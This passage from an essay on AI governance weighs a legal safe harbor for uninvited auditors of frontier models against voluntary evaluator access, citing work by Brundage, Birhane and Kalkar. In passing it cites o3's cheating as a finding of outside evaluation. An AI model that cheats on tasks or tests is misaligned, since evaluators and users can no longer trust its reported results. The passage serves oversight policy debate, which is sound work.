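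A safe harbor would let outsiders conduct audits without being invited, set their own questions and publish their findings. It would cost little public money. Birhane, Steed and colleagues observe in *AI auditing* (2024) that contracted auditors typically try to limit the company's liability, which an uninvited auditor has no reason to do.

This remedy suits frontier models better than hiring algorithms, because outsiders already have access to the product. Uninvited testers also get the same service as customers, while invited testers may get special treatment. Brundage and colleagues point out that special treatment would spoil some tests, such as those of how well a company detects misuse across many accounts.

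The main objection is that someone seeking help with a weapon could claim to be doing research. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only people who test in good faith, follow disclosed rules and report problems responsibly. That protection is weak if the developer decides who acted in good faith.

They also want some protection for invited auditors. A company might sue an auditor whose honest report hurt its share price, and a small nonprofit could not afford many such cases. But if the law shielded auditors completely, a careless one would have less to fear, and neither the developer nor the auditor might be liable to people harmed by a model.

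Even a good safe harbor covers only released products. It doesn't give outsiders access to models that a company uses only internally, so it would not have replaced any of METR's reviews at Anthropic.

### The case for voluntary access now

Developers describe outside assessment as a supplement to their own work. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that it can help confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate". That phrase lets the developer decide what is appropriate, but time is a better argument for voluntary access.

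According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers, but only from 2028. If each leading developer releases a model every two months, it will release about six more before then. Voluntary access has already led to useful discoveries, such as o3's cheating and the miscounted survey answer at Anthropic. Evaluators also need practice, and lawmakers need to see which kinds of access produce good evidence before they make access a legal right.

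Kalkar and colleagues reply that people may come to accept evaluation on the developer's terms as normal. Self-selection is also a problem, as it was with hiring audits, because a developer that suspects something is seriously wrong can delay the evaluation, narrow its questions or invite no evaluators.

These are good reasons to want a law, but they don't give an evaluator much reason to refuse access in the meantime. If METR had refused, both it and the public would know less about Anthropic's models. An evaluator can ask for terms that still hold after an unfavorable report. For example, a developer could promise access for a fixed number of years and agree that if it ends the arrangement early, both sides may say so publicly and explain why. A developer that expects to behave well would give up very little by signing this.
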